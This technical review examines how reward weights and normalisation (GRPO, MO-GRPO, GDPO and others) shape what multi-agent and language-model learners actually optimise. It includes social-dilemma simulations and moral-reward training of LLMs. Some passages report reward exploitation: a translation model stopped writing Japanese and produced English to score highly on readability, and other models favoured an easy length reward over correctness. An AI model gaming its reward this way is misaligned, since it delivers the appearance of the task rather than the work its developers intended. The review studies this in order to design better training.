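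A cooperative majority did not make selfish agents cooperate. Among eight utilitarians, the lone selfish agent's cooperation rate fell to about 10 per cent in the second half of training. Among eight equality agents, it stayed near 40 per cent for much longer, although equality agents cooperated less than utilitarians. With these payoffs, the equality reward is 1 if both players make the same move and 0 otherwise, so an equality agent does best by matching its partner. If it expects its partner to repeat a move, it will copy that move. Selfish agents can gain by cooperating with partners that copy them, but not with partners that cooperate regardless.

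However, equality majorities reached equal payoffs through mutual defection as often as through mutual cooperation, and they cooperated less overall than the other three moral majorities.

### Reputation as part of the reward

None of these agents trades payoff against a separate second value. Several recent models do, with reputation as the second value. They place agents on a square grid, where each plays with its four nearest neighbours, and use the reward

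(1 − ω) × payoff + ω × reputation

The simplest version is in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026). A player earns 1 from each neighbour if both cooperate, b for defecting against a cooperating neighbour, and 0 otherwise, with b between 1 and 2. Its reputation rises by 1 when it cooperates and falls by 1 when it defects, staying between 0 and 100. The researchers rescale payoff and reputation to between 0 and 1, so the weight has a clearer meaning than in models that don't rescale them.

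Cooperation increased with ω at every tested level of temptation b. In one set of runs with b = 1.05, cooperators and defectors remained scattered at ω = 0, cooperators formed large clusters at ω = 0.5, and the only defectors left at ω = 1 were isolated. Every agent in a population had the same ω, so the experiments don't show what would happen to a single agent that cared about its reputation if the others didn't care about theirs.

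The effect of the weight depended on the agents' learning rate and discount factor. At ω = 0.3, cooperators took over most of the grid with a learning rate of 0.1, but a rate of 0.3 made their clusters less stable. As the learning rate approached zero, the weight stopped mattering, because an agent that never updates its table cannot respond to any reward. Raising the discount factor from 0.6 to 0.9 strengthened the effect of reputation, but the effect disappeared as the discount factor approached 1.

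A rough calculation suggests why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose b = 1.05 and all four neighbours cooperate. Defecting adds 0.2 to a player's payoff, or about 0.048 after scaling. Cooperating leaves its reputation 2 points higher than defecting would, or 0.02 after scaling. If only the present round counted, reputation would outweigh payoff when ω was above 0.70. But reputation carries over to later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, a lasting difference of 0.02 adds up to 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, and the threshold falls to about 0.11. This fits the widespread cooperation in the simulation at ω = 0.3.

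The calculation implies that a discount factor closer to 1 should help even more, but in the simulations it had the opposite effect. Du and colleagues suggest that distant rewards mask the immediate advantage of a better reputation. They also tried a discount factor of exactly 1, where the return of an endless game is infinite and the values in the table cannot converge. The failure there is better evidence about this learning method than about agents that care about the future.

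### Cooperators who earn nothing

The calculation also leaves out the upper limit on reputation. A player at 100 drops to 99 when it defects and returns to 100 when it next cooperates, so it could alternate between the two with almost no loss of reputation. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a rule that makes this harder. In the experiments that varied the weight, a player with a reputation of 50 or more loses 3 points for defecting and gains only 1 for cooperating. A player below 50 gains 3 for cooperating and loses 1 for defecting, which makes it easier to recover from a bad record.

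They scaled reputation to have the same range as payoff and derived a condition for cooperation to give the higher reward in a single round. With these reputation changes, a player should cooperate if the number of its neighbours that cooperate is below

[ω / (1 − ω)] × 16b / [100(b − 1)]

At b = 1.5, this limit is 0.05 for ω = 0.1, 0.72 for ω = 0.6 and 4.32 for ω = 0.9. A player has four neighbours, so at ω = 0.9 it should always cooperate. At ω = 0.6 it should cooperate only if all its neighbours defect.

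The simulations matched this pattern. Defection dominated at ω = 0.1, and nearly everyone cooperated at ω = 0.9. At ω = 0.6, about 60 per cent of players cooperated and the grid settled into something like a chessboard, where about 97 per cent of the cooperators' neighbours were defectors.

In a perfect chessboard pattern, each defector would earn 4 × 1.5 = 6 per round from its neighbours and each cooperator would earn nothing. The average payoff would be 3, compared with 4 if everyone cooperated and 0 if everyone defected. A cooperator with a full reputation would still get a higher combined reward (0.6 × 6 = 3.6) than a defector with no reputation (0.4 × 6 = 2.4). As with the altruist in the prisoner's dilemma, someone who looked only at the agents' rewards would not notice the exploitation. All the players have the same weight, so their roles come from their positions and histories.

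A defector on this board could raise its score from 2.4 to 0.4 × 4 + 3.6 = 5.2 per round by cooperating until it had a full reputation, provided its neighbours continued to cooperate. But this would take about 66 rounds of cooperation, and the agents in the main simulations had a discount factor of 0.8, so they valued a reward 20 rounds away at only about 1 per cent of its full value.

Some of the cooperation in this model comes from its exploration rule rather than the weight. Players explore more when their reputation is worse than their neighbours'. With a base rate of 2 per cent and the strongest version of the rule, a player 50 points below its neighbours' average moves at random about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a player 50 points above. The rule increased cooperation even when Li and colleagues set ω to 0. Low-reputation players, mostly defectors,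 tried cooperating more often, and high-reputation players defected by accident less often.

### A threshold in a public-goods game

Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, studied groups of five whose members can contribute to a common fund. The fund grows by a fixed factor and everyone gets an equal share. Cooperators contribute more when more of the group cooperates and when the player at its centre has a good reputation. The agents learn with two Q-tables, one to pick the best next action and the other to estimate its value. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the highest of several noisy estimates.

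When contributions doubled, high cooperation required a reputation weight above 0.22 and reputations that responded quickly enough to behaviour. With the same doubling, the agents' learned values favoured defection at ω = 0.1 and cooperation at ω = 0.2. When contributions tripled, cooperation was at least moderate at every setting.

A calculation gives a threshold in the same range. Suppose that everyone cooperates and has the same reputation, and contributions double. A player that defects then gains 1.4 per round over its five groups. At the sensitivity the researchers used for these values, cooperating raises its reputation by 2 points in the next round compared with defecting, and a fifth of this difference fades in every round after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference is worth about 6.4 in total. Cooperation is better if

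6.4ω > 1.4(1 − ω), or ω > 0.18

The reward uses the reputation that a player brings into the round, so cooperating does not increase the player's reward in that round. An agent that ignored the future would defect at any weight on reputation below 1. Reputation runs from 1 to 10 and payoff has a different range, so a weight of 0.22 in this game is not comparable with the same weight in the two grid models that scale their rewards.

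Some players kept an intermediate reputation by switching between cooperating and defecting. Strict alternation would keep a player's reputation between about 4.4 and 5.6. Xie and Szolnoki interpret this behavior as a compromise between the benefits of a good reputation and the sacrifice needed to maintain it.

### A weight that rises with the neighbours' reputation

Reputation can also set the weight on another value. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a reward that combines its own payoff with the average payoff of its four neighbours. The weight on the neighbours' payoff is their average reputation, from 0 to 1. An agent is therefore rewarded only for its own payoff when its neighbours are defectors with no reputation, and only for theirs when they are cooperators with full reputation. This protects it from the exploitation by defectors that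 an unconditional altruist would face.

In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting costs a player b on average and gives each neighbour 1 + b. Each neighbour averages its payoff over four games, so the neighbours' average rises by (1 + b) / 4. If r is the neighbours' average reputation, cooperation gives the higher reward when

r(1 + b) / 4 > (1 − r)b, or r > 4b / (1 + 5b)

If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, three cooperating neighbours out of four are enough for cooperation at every b in the model (up to 1). Two are enough only if b is below one-third. Cooperation is therefore easy to maintain inside a cluster but hard to start outside one.

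This produced an abrupt change in the simulations. Populations could reach full cooperation at b up to 0.42, but at higher temptations they collapsed into full defection. Near the change, the outcome depended on the random starting conditions. At b = 0.47, some populations reached about 80 per cent cooperation and others none at all, under the same rules and settings. In the successful runs, a few clusters of cooperators survived an early wave of defection and then spread.

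Raising the learning rate took the population from high cooperation to full defection, and raising the discount factor, which makes agents value future rewards more, did the reverse. Zhao and colleagues tested discount factors up to 0.98 and found cooperation only where the learning rate was small and the discount factor large. Li and colleagues report the same tendency for values between 0.1 and 0.9. A designer who copied a weight from one of these models but used a higher learning rate could therefore get defection instead of cooperation.

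### Concern for others in simulated worlds

A grid player only chooses whether to cooperate or defect. In richer simulated worlds, agents see an image of their surroundings, move about, and must learn what counts as cooperation. A table of values would be far too large, so the agents use deep neural networks.

Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer showed in 2018 that making one agent care about its partners' rewards can help a group of learners in games like the stag hunt, and that the agent itself can profit. The stag hunt payoffs from the background section (4, 3, 2 and 0) show how this can work. A selfish agent hunts the stag only if its partner is more than two-thirds likely to do so, but for an agent with a weight of 0.5 on its partner's payoff, the threshold is one-sixth. That agent may therefore start hunting the stag while its partner still mostly catches hares. This gives the partner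 a reason to hunt the stag too, and if it does, both agents earn 4 instead of 2.

Also in 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave agents inequity aversion in two five-player games. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as players pick more of them, so greedy players can destroy the supply. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Guilt about being ahead helped groups provide the public good in Cleanup. Envy helped in Harvest because it led agents to punish those who took too much. In both games, rewards come long after the actions that make them possible, and inequity aversion gave agents an earlier signal that something was wrong. Tennant and colleagues note that other types of agent could exploit these ones.

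### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents in the same group different degrees of concern for others. They borrowed a measure from social psychology, social value orientation, which describes as an angle how a person prefers to divide rewards. The angle for an actual division is

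θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent earns 3 and the others earn 3 on average, the angle is 45°. If it earns 4 and they earn 1, the angle is about 14°, and if it earns 1 and they earn 4, about 76°. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and its utility is

U = own reward − w × |θ* − θ|

The formula has two settings that are easy to confuse. The target angle sets the division of rewards the agent aims for, and the ratio weight w sets how heavily it is penalized for missing that target. The angle depends only on the proportions, so an agent with a target of 45° prefers 100 each to 1 each only because its own reward is larger. An agent with a target of 90° is closest to its target when it earns nothing. It can get there by helping the others or by refusing rewards for itself, which benefits no one.

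The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing a group of five for each episode of Cleanup or HarvestPatch. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which a patch of apples dies permanently once players pick all its apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around a mean with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The table gives the average group reward at the end of training.

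| Target angles | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 2 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Concern for others raised the group's reward in both games, gradually in HarvestPatch and suddenly in Cleanup. At a mean of 60°, the standard deviation of the reward in Cleanup was larger than its average, so probably only some populations learned to keep the river clean. The sudden rise resembles the jump that Willis and colleagues found when they measured how self-interested agents can be and still cooperate in a dilemma.

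The best result in Cleanup came from a mixed population, but this is weak evidence that diversity helped. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the result may be due to the angle rather than the mix. A target of 75° still allows an agent to earn about a quarter of what the others earn on average, whereas a target of 90° penalises every apple it eats. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared directly only at 45°, where the mixed ones earned 98 points more in HarvestPatch and 5 more in Cleanup. The HarvestPatch gap is less than half the standard deviation among the mixed populations.

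Uniformly altruistic populations did well as groups, but a small share of the agents earned most of the rewards. As in the two-player theory, equal weights do not guarantee equal outcomes. McKee and colleagues describe a general problem in uniform populations, where some agents stop collecting rewards and do the prosocial work regardless of who else is in the group. The gain then goes to other agents with exactly the same target.

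In 2023, Udari Madhushani and colleagues extended the work on social value orientation to dilemmas with other incentive structures. Agents with different orientations again learned noticeably different behaviour. The researchers then trained new agents to respond as well as possible to this varied group. In some situations, the new agents did better with partners they had never met, apparently because they had learned to adjust to each partner. A selfish agent with this skill could cooperate with partners who reciprocate and exploit those who don't, so the benefit to the group depends on who the partners are.

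### Weights that an owner can change after training

All these agents keep the objective weight they were trained with. In 2021, David O'Callaghan and Patrick Mannion used multi-objective learning to build "tunable" agents for sequential social dilemmas. An operator can shift a trained agent between cooperative and competitive behaviour by changing its objective weights, without retraining it.

An adjustable weight gives an owner some protection against exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma of Tennant and colleagues, the owner of a utilitarian agent that keeps earning 1 could lower the weight on the partner's payoff below one-third, so that the agent earns 2 instead. The owner of an agent in a cooperating pair could do the same to raise its payoff from 3 to 4, at least until the partner's owner noticed and lowered the partner's weight too.

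## Training language models on several rewards: written weight and real influence

The designer of a small game sets the payoffs, so they can work out how much influence a weight of 0.5 has. Developers who train language models seldom can, because their rewards come from other programs, such as a checker that compares an answer with a known solution, a length counter, or a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. These scores vary over very different ranges, and the ranges shift as the model learns, so an objective's effective weight can differ greatly from its written weight.

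### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. Graders score every answer on each objective, and the training program combines the scores into a weighted sum S. It then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (S − group mean of S) / group standard deviation of S

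The program changes the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Older methods train a second network to predict how well the model will do on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which takes less compute.

Suppose a group has only two answers. Answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness, which plays the part of payoff here, and 0.2 for fairness. Answer B scores 0.6 and 0.7. With a weight of ω on fairness, A leads by

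0.3(1 − ω) − 0.5ω = 0.3 − 0.8ω

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of this lead. If A is ahead by any amount, the advantages are +0.71 for A and −0.71 for B. Raising ω from 0 to 0.37 therefore leaves both advantages unchanged, and crossing 0.375 reverses them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) states more generally that, with two answers, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference. Across thousands of prompts, the pairs reverse at different weights, so a higher ω still affects training, but it never affects a pair in which one answer is better on both objectives.

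### Why spread acts like weight

With more answers, the sizes of the differences between scores start to matter. In this invented group of four, the helpfulness scores are ten times as far apart as the fairness scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Fairness | Advantage at ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.95 |

Being helpful raises an answer's advantage by 1.72, and being fair raises it by 0.17. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the formula behind this. An objective's influence is its written weight times the standard deviation of its scores, divided by the standard deviation of S. The last term is the same for every objective, so the effective weight on the second value, as a share of the total, is

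ωσ₂ / [(1 − ω)σ₁ + ωσ₂]

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of payoff and the second value. In the table it is about 0.09, and the developer would have to write ω = 0.91 to give the two objectives equal influence.

This has the same effect as rescaling a reward, except that the scale depends on the answers the model writes. Suppose helpfulness and fairness are both pass-or-fail checks, and the model passes each half the time. At ω = 0.5, the effective weight on fairness is also 0.5. Once the model passes the fairness check 99 per cent of the time, the standard deviation of that score falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, and the effective weight falls to 0.17, even though ω is still 0.5.

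Dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it does not cause the imbalance within the group. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the numerator keeps the relative weights, while rewards with a large scale dominate the shared denominator. The division matters when comparing one prompt with another. If all the answers to a prompt are equally helpful, fairness alone determines their advantages, and the division makes these equally large for any ω above zero. This is a drawback if the differences in fairness are only grading errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when scores were noisy and close together, but made little difference in maths, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong.

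### The neglected objective

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that when objectives are uncorrelated and groups are large, each objective's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. To even out this influence, their method normalises each objective's scores separately within the group before adding them, which gives uncorrelated objectives equal influence.

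They first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of 50 options with unknown average rewards. Each option gave three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The test shows that noise in one reward can drown out useful information in another, but it does not test a trade-off, because the same option was best on average for all three rewards.

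In a real example, the researchers trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. They then used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the translations with those of the original model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Training method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
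| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, and GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output was a simple English sentence instead of a Japanese translation, and it scored 0.99 for readability.

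The same thing happened in Chinese, where 68.7 per cent of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 per cent for the original model and 5.6 per cent for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language cut GRPO's figure to 1.2 per cent and raised the judge's preference for its translations from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. Much of the damage therefore came from a readability reward that accepted English, and normalisation mainly limited how far the model could exploit that reward.

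MO-GRPO gives every objective the same coefficient. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a problem when some objectives matter more than others, as with safety and style. In another test, a reward model that favoured long answers competed with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, which the researchers considered the right result. A developer who cared more about one of the two would consider it a failure to train.

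### Normalising each reward, then weighting it

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, but multiplies each normalised score by a written weight before adding the scores together. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts to keep updates a similar size however many rewards there are.

GDPO is meant to preserve information that GRPO loses. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer passes one more check than the other or two more. GDPO gives ±0.71 for one more check and ±1.41 for two. In the earlier example of answers A and B, GDPO gives A an advantage of 0.71(1 − 2ω) before the final step. This advantage changes gradually with the weight, but the value of ω above which B is favored moves from 0.375 to 0.5, because GDPO counts B's lead in fairness (0.5) the same as A's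 smaller lead in helpfulness (0.3).

In a tool-calling task, the model had to call the right software functions in a required format. Over five runs with Qwen2.5 1.5B, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent for accuracy and 80.7 per cent for correct format, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. The model trained with GRPO without the division never learned the format. With a 3B model, GDPO's gains over GRPO fell to 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. In a coding task with three rewards, models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO, with fewer bugs and fewer over-long answers.

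### When the easy objective wins

Liu and colleagues also trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The length reward was much easier to learn. A 1.5B model reached a nearly perfect length score within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, and its correctness dropped during that time.

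Liu and colleagues then tried to make DeepSeek-R1-7B put correctness first by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the first two reductions changed the share of over-long answers by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that a model may favour an easy objective regardless of its weight.

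A simpler explanation for the GRPO result may be that the model was maximising the weighted sum it was given, in which a large gain in brevity outweighs a small loss of accuracy. At equal weights, GRPO cut the share of over-long answers on AIME from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent and lowered accuracy from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent. The average length reward therefore rose by about 0.84, and the average correctness reward fell by about 0.05. Short answers have the higher weighted sum whenever the ratio of the length weight to the correctness weight is above 0.05 / 0.84, or about 0.06, and all four ratios were well above this. The calculation is rough because the figures come from test problems and the model could also have settled on something in between, so the true threshold may differ.

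Liu and colleagues recommend changing the reward itself so that the model earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct. Under the original reward with equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both score 1. Under the conditional reward, a short wrong answer scores 0, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The table gives the results on AIME.

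| Training method | Length reward | Accuracy | Over-long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Original | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Original | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward, GDPO made the model's answers more accurate and much shorter than before training. The weight also became more useful, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers under both methods.

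Under this condition, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, but a less accurate model can still earn a higher average reward. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time with long answers averages 0.6, while one that is right half the time with short answers averages 0.5(1 + w), which is higher if w exceeds 0.2. A conditional reward can also give the easier objective too little influence. If the model hardly ever satisfies the harder objective, it gets almost no reward for the easier one and has little chance to learn it.

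### Exchange rates between scores or between spreads

Normalising each reward separately changes what its weight means. In the group of four answers, equal weights after normalisation make a gain of 0.1 in fairness count as much as a gain of 1 in helpfulness. This may be sensible if the two scales are arbitrary, but it would be a mistake if both scores were in dollars.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, make this objection for truck engines, where they had already put six objectives, including fuel use and battery wear, on a common scale. They prove that normalising each objective separately divides its weight by the current spread of its scores, so the trade-off shifts whenever the policy changes. Normalising only the total preserves the intended exchange rate, but objectives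 whose scores vary little then have little influence.

Girgis and colleagues prefer to normalise constraints separately when their multipliers adjust during training. With normalisation of the total alone, raising one multiplier changes the shared denominator, which also changes the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. In a grid world, a driving simulation and a maths task, their version kept closer to the specified limits. Rownak and colleagues want to preserve a stated exchange rate, while Girgis and colleagues want a predictable response to a changing multiplier.

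### Objectives that interfere

Even with suitable scales, training on one objective can undo progress on another. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that for a small training step of size η,

change in an objective's average score ≈ η × covariance of that score with S

The covariance is positive if answers with a high total also tend to do well on that objective. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04, brevity has a variance of 0.16, and their covariance is −0.06 because short answers are more often wrong. With a weight of ω on brevity, the covariance of accuracy with the total is

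0.04(1 − ω) − 0.06ω = 0.04 − 0.10ω

Above ω = 0.4, the next step makes the model less accurate even though its total score rises.

Lu and Jiang compared nine established ways of combining objectives, plus one of their own, on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They counted interference when one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. On maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, 19 of 30 runs on three small models showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of the 19 used the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the ordinary weighted sum on Qwen3 1.7B, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

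Training on several objectives accounts for most of the decline. A Qwen2.5 model trained on accuracy alone ended at 0.535, while the same model trained on all three objectives ended at 0.359. In a summarisation task, the average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and the score for covering the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

The covariance formula did not predict all of this. On the maths problems, accuracy had a negative covariance with the total for fewer than 1 per cent of prompts, yet accuracy still fell from about 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the fact that the formula describes one small training step, not where training ends up.

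The paper's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target, and never lowers it directly. With a high covariance target for accuracy, final accuracy on the maths problems rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. But the covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74 per cent of the total. The improvement may therefore have come from a steadily rising weight rather than from the feedback.

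Raising an objective's weight can even lower its score. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models learned to write formal descriptions of processes, with rewards for syntax, meaning and ease of understanding. Increasing syntax's share of the weight from a third to 60 per cent lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. The theoretical guarantee that a higher weight never lowers its own objective holds only if the agent finds the best policy. Here the model collapsed into a narrow set of outputs that mostly broke the rules. Changing the weights failed completely with a Llama model and partly worked with a Qwen model.

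### Weights that change during training

Some researchers let the training program adjust the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers two methods. The first, for developers who know what trade-off they want, keeps their weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor of up to 2 when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front, or by 0.5 when it does not.

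Under GRPO, the results for Qwen3 8B on maths problems were mixed. When the developers' weights favoured accuracy, all three objectives improved slightly, with accuracy rising from 0.832 to 0.850. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. In standard GRPO, a factor that multiplies every score in a group cancels out during normalisation. If the experiment used the standard formula, these differences were probably due to chance.

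The second method works without a stated preference. It measures how each objective would change the model and gives more weight to objectives whose changes are large and in a similar direction to the others'. Under GRPO, it matched the best fixed weighting on accuracy (0.836) and shortened answers from 831 tokens to 650. The weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. The method helped little with Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where shorter answers consistently reduced accuracy.

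*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that measuring these directions made each training step take 159 to 189 per cent longer. Its own method adds less than 3 per cent. It weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), to shift emphasis away from rewards the model has already mastered. If all answers score exactly the same on a reward, normalising each reward separately gives that reward no influence, and *JudgePanel* (2026) notes that fixed weights cannot transfer its share to harder objectives. If the scores are nearly the same, normalisation inflates their small random differences until they count as much as real ones.

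SAW raised the tool-calling accuracy of a 1.5B model from 32.6 to 33.5 per cent under GRPO and from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent under GDPO. On summaries marked out of 20, it raised scores by 0.60 points under GRPO and 0.27 under GDPO. He et al. tested SAW with only two rewards at a time.

The rule could be risky for a moral norm. Suppose the model obeys a norm in 99 per cent of answers and passes a helpfulness check in half of them. The coefficients of variation are about 0.1 and 1, so SAW gives the norm a weight of 0.09. Under GRPO, the norm's small spread reduces its effective weight further, to about 0.02. If rare violations matter most, the developer would want the norm to have the larger weight. SAW allows for this with a separate priority weight, which the developer must choose.

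| Method | Assumption about the intended trade-off |
|---|---|
| GRPO on a weighted sum | Weights are exchange rates between raw scores |
| MO-GRPO | Every objective matters equally after normalisation |
| GDPO | Weights are exchange rates between normalised scores |
| Conditional reward | The easier objective counts only once the harder one is met |
| COVER | An objective deserves more weight when its covariance falls below a target |
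| Pareto-front bonus | The developer's weights are right, and extending the front is good |
| Direction-based weights | The developer has no stated preference |
| SAW | Objectives with more relative variation deserve more attention |

### Measuring the effective weight

To calculate an effective weight, a developer needs the standard deviation of each objective's scores within groups of answers to the same prompt. Pooling all prompts would include differences in difficulty between prompts, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. The developer has to repeat the measurement during training. They should also record how often an objective's scores do not vary within a group, because only the other objectives then affect the update.

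If two objectives rise and fall together, rewarding one also rewards the other, so the simple formula understates the influence of both. The covariance of each objective with the total includes this effect and shows whether the next small training step is expected to raise or lower that objective. A reward made of random numbers could also have a high effective weight under the formula, even though the model would learn nothing from it. Scoring the same answers twice would show how much of the spread comes from an inconsistent grader.

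These measurements describe how strongly each reward influences the next update. To learn how a weight affects the finished model, the developer has to train at several weights and score each objective separately on new prompts, preferably with a grader not used in training. In the maths experiment, a developer who compared only length weights of 1 and 0.5 would have concluded that the weight hardly mattered.

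## Language models trained to weigh payoff against a moral rule

Imperfect graders and shifting scales make it hard to tell how a weight affects a language model. Simple games remove both problems, because a table fixes every payoff and a program can check whether the model broke a rule. But the studies that trained language models on these games mostly used one or two weights, so we can learn more from them about the effects of different rewards than about thresholds.

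### Payoff, a norm, or both

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the moral rewards from their earlier simulations to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the prompt, the researchers showed the payoffs and both players' previous moves, but called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game. They also asked for the move that would earn the most points, even when the training rewarded something else.

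The main opponent was a fixed program that played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. The researchers trained the model five times on each reward, with a penalty of 6 for any answer that was not a legal move.

| Reward | Formula for each round | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Own payoff | Defects almost every time |
| Norm ("deontological") | −3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Almost never breaks the norm, and mostly cooperates |
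| Total payoff ("utilitarian") | Own payoff + opponent's payoff | Cooperates |
| Payoff and norm | Own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the norm | Avoids breaking the norm, but defects about half the time |

If each violation counts as −1 on the second value, the combined reward has a ratio weight of 3, or ω = 0.75. Only this reward produced a model that followed the norm and still defected often.

Defecting earns 1 more point than cooperating in the current round, whatever the opponent does. The penalty of 3 for defecting outweighs that point, but it applies only after the opponent has cooperated. A model that looks one round ahead should therefore cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, which is tit-for-tat. Neither part of the reward would produce this strategy alone, since payoff favours defection every time and the norm penalises neither move after the opponent has defected.

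The even split between cooperation and defection fits this explanation. Each training game started from random previous moves. Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating if both previous moves were cooperation, keep defecting if both were defection, and swap moves every round if they differed. On average across these starts, each player cooperates half the time.

The model trained only on payoff learned to defect, even though defecting earns less against a tit-for-tat player. After a cooperative start, five rounds of cooperation earn 15 points and five rounds of defection earn 8. The training probably scored each move by its immediate reward alone. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the same software library and note in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that its standard version works this way.

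If the model with the combined reward played exact tit-for-tat, it would average 2 points a round from random starts, compared with 1.3 for constant defection. The moral penalty would then have raised its material payoff. The proof that a higher weight never raises payoff does not apply, because the payoff-only model had not found its best policy against tit-for-tat.

According to the one-round calculation, any penalty above 1 should have the same effect and any penalty below 1 should have none. Tennant and colleagues report results for only one penalty, so this prediction remains untested. They also excluded runs in which the model never learned to give a legal answer, which happened in one in six early runs. When the opponent was a second language model learning at the same time, the models trained on total payoff or the combined reward defected slightly more, while the other two models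 behaved much as before.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on payoff plus a moral term, always with a coefficient of 0.5. The effects on ordinary ethics tests were mixed. The largest model chose slightly better actions in short scenarios, but its accuracy at judging right and wrong fell by about 11 percentage points.

### What carries over to other games

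Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish training. They trained models on payoff for 500 updates, then on the norm or total payoff for another 500. Selfish play declined, but the retrained models still cooperated less than models that had the moral reward throughout. In later tests the two groups played similarly, though the retrained models scored somewhat worse on the moral measures.

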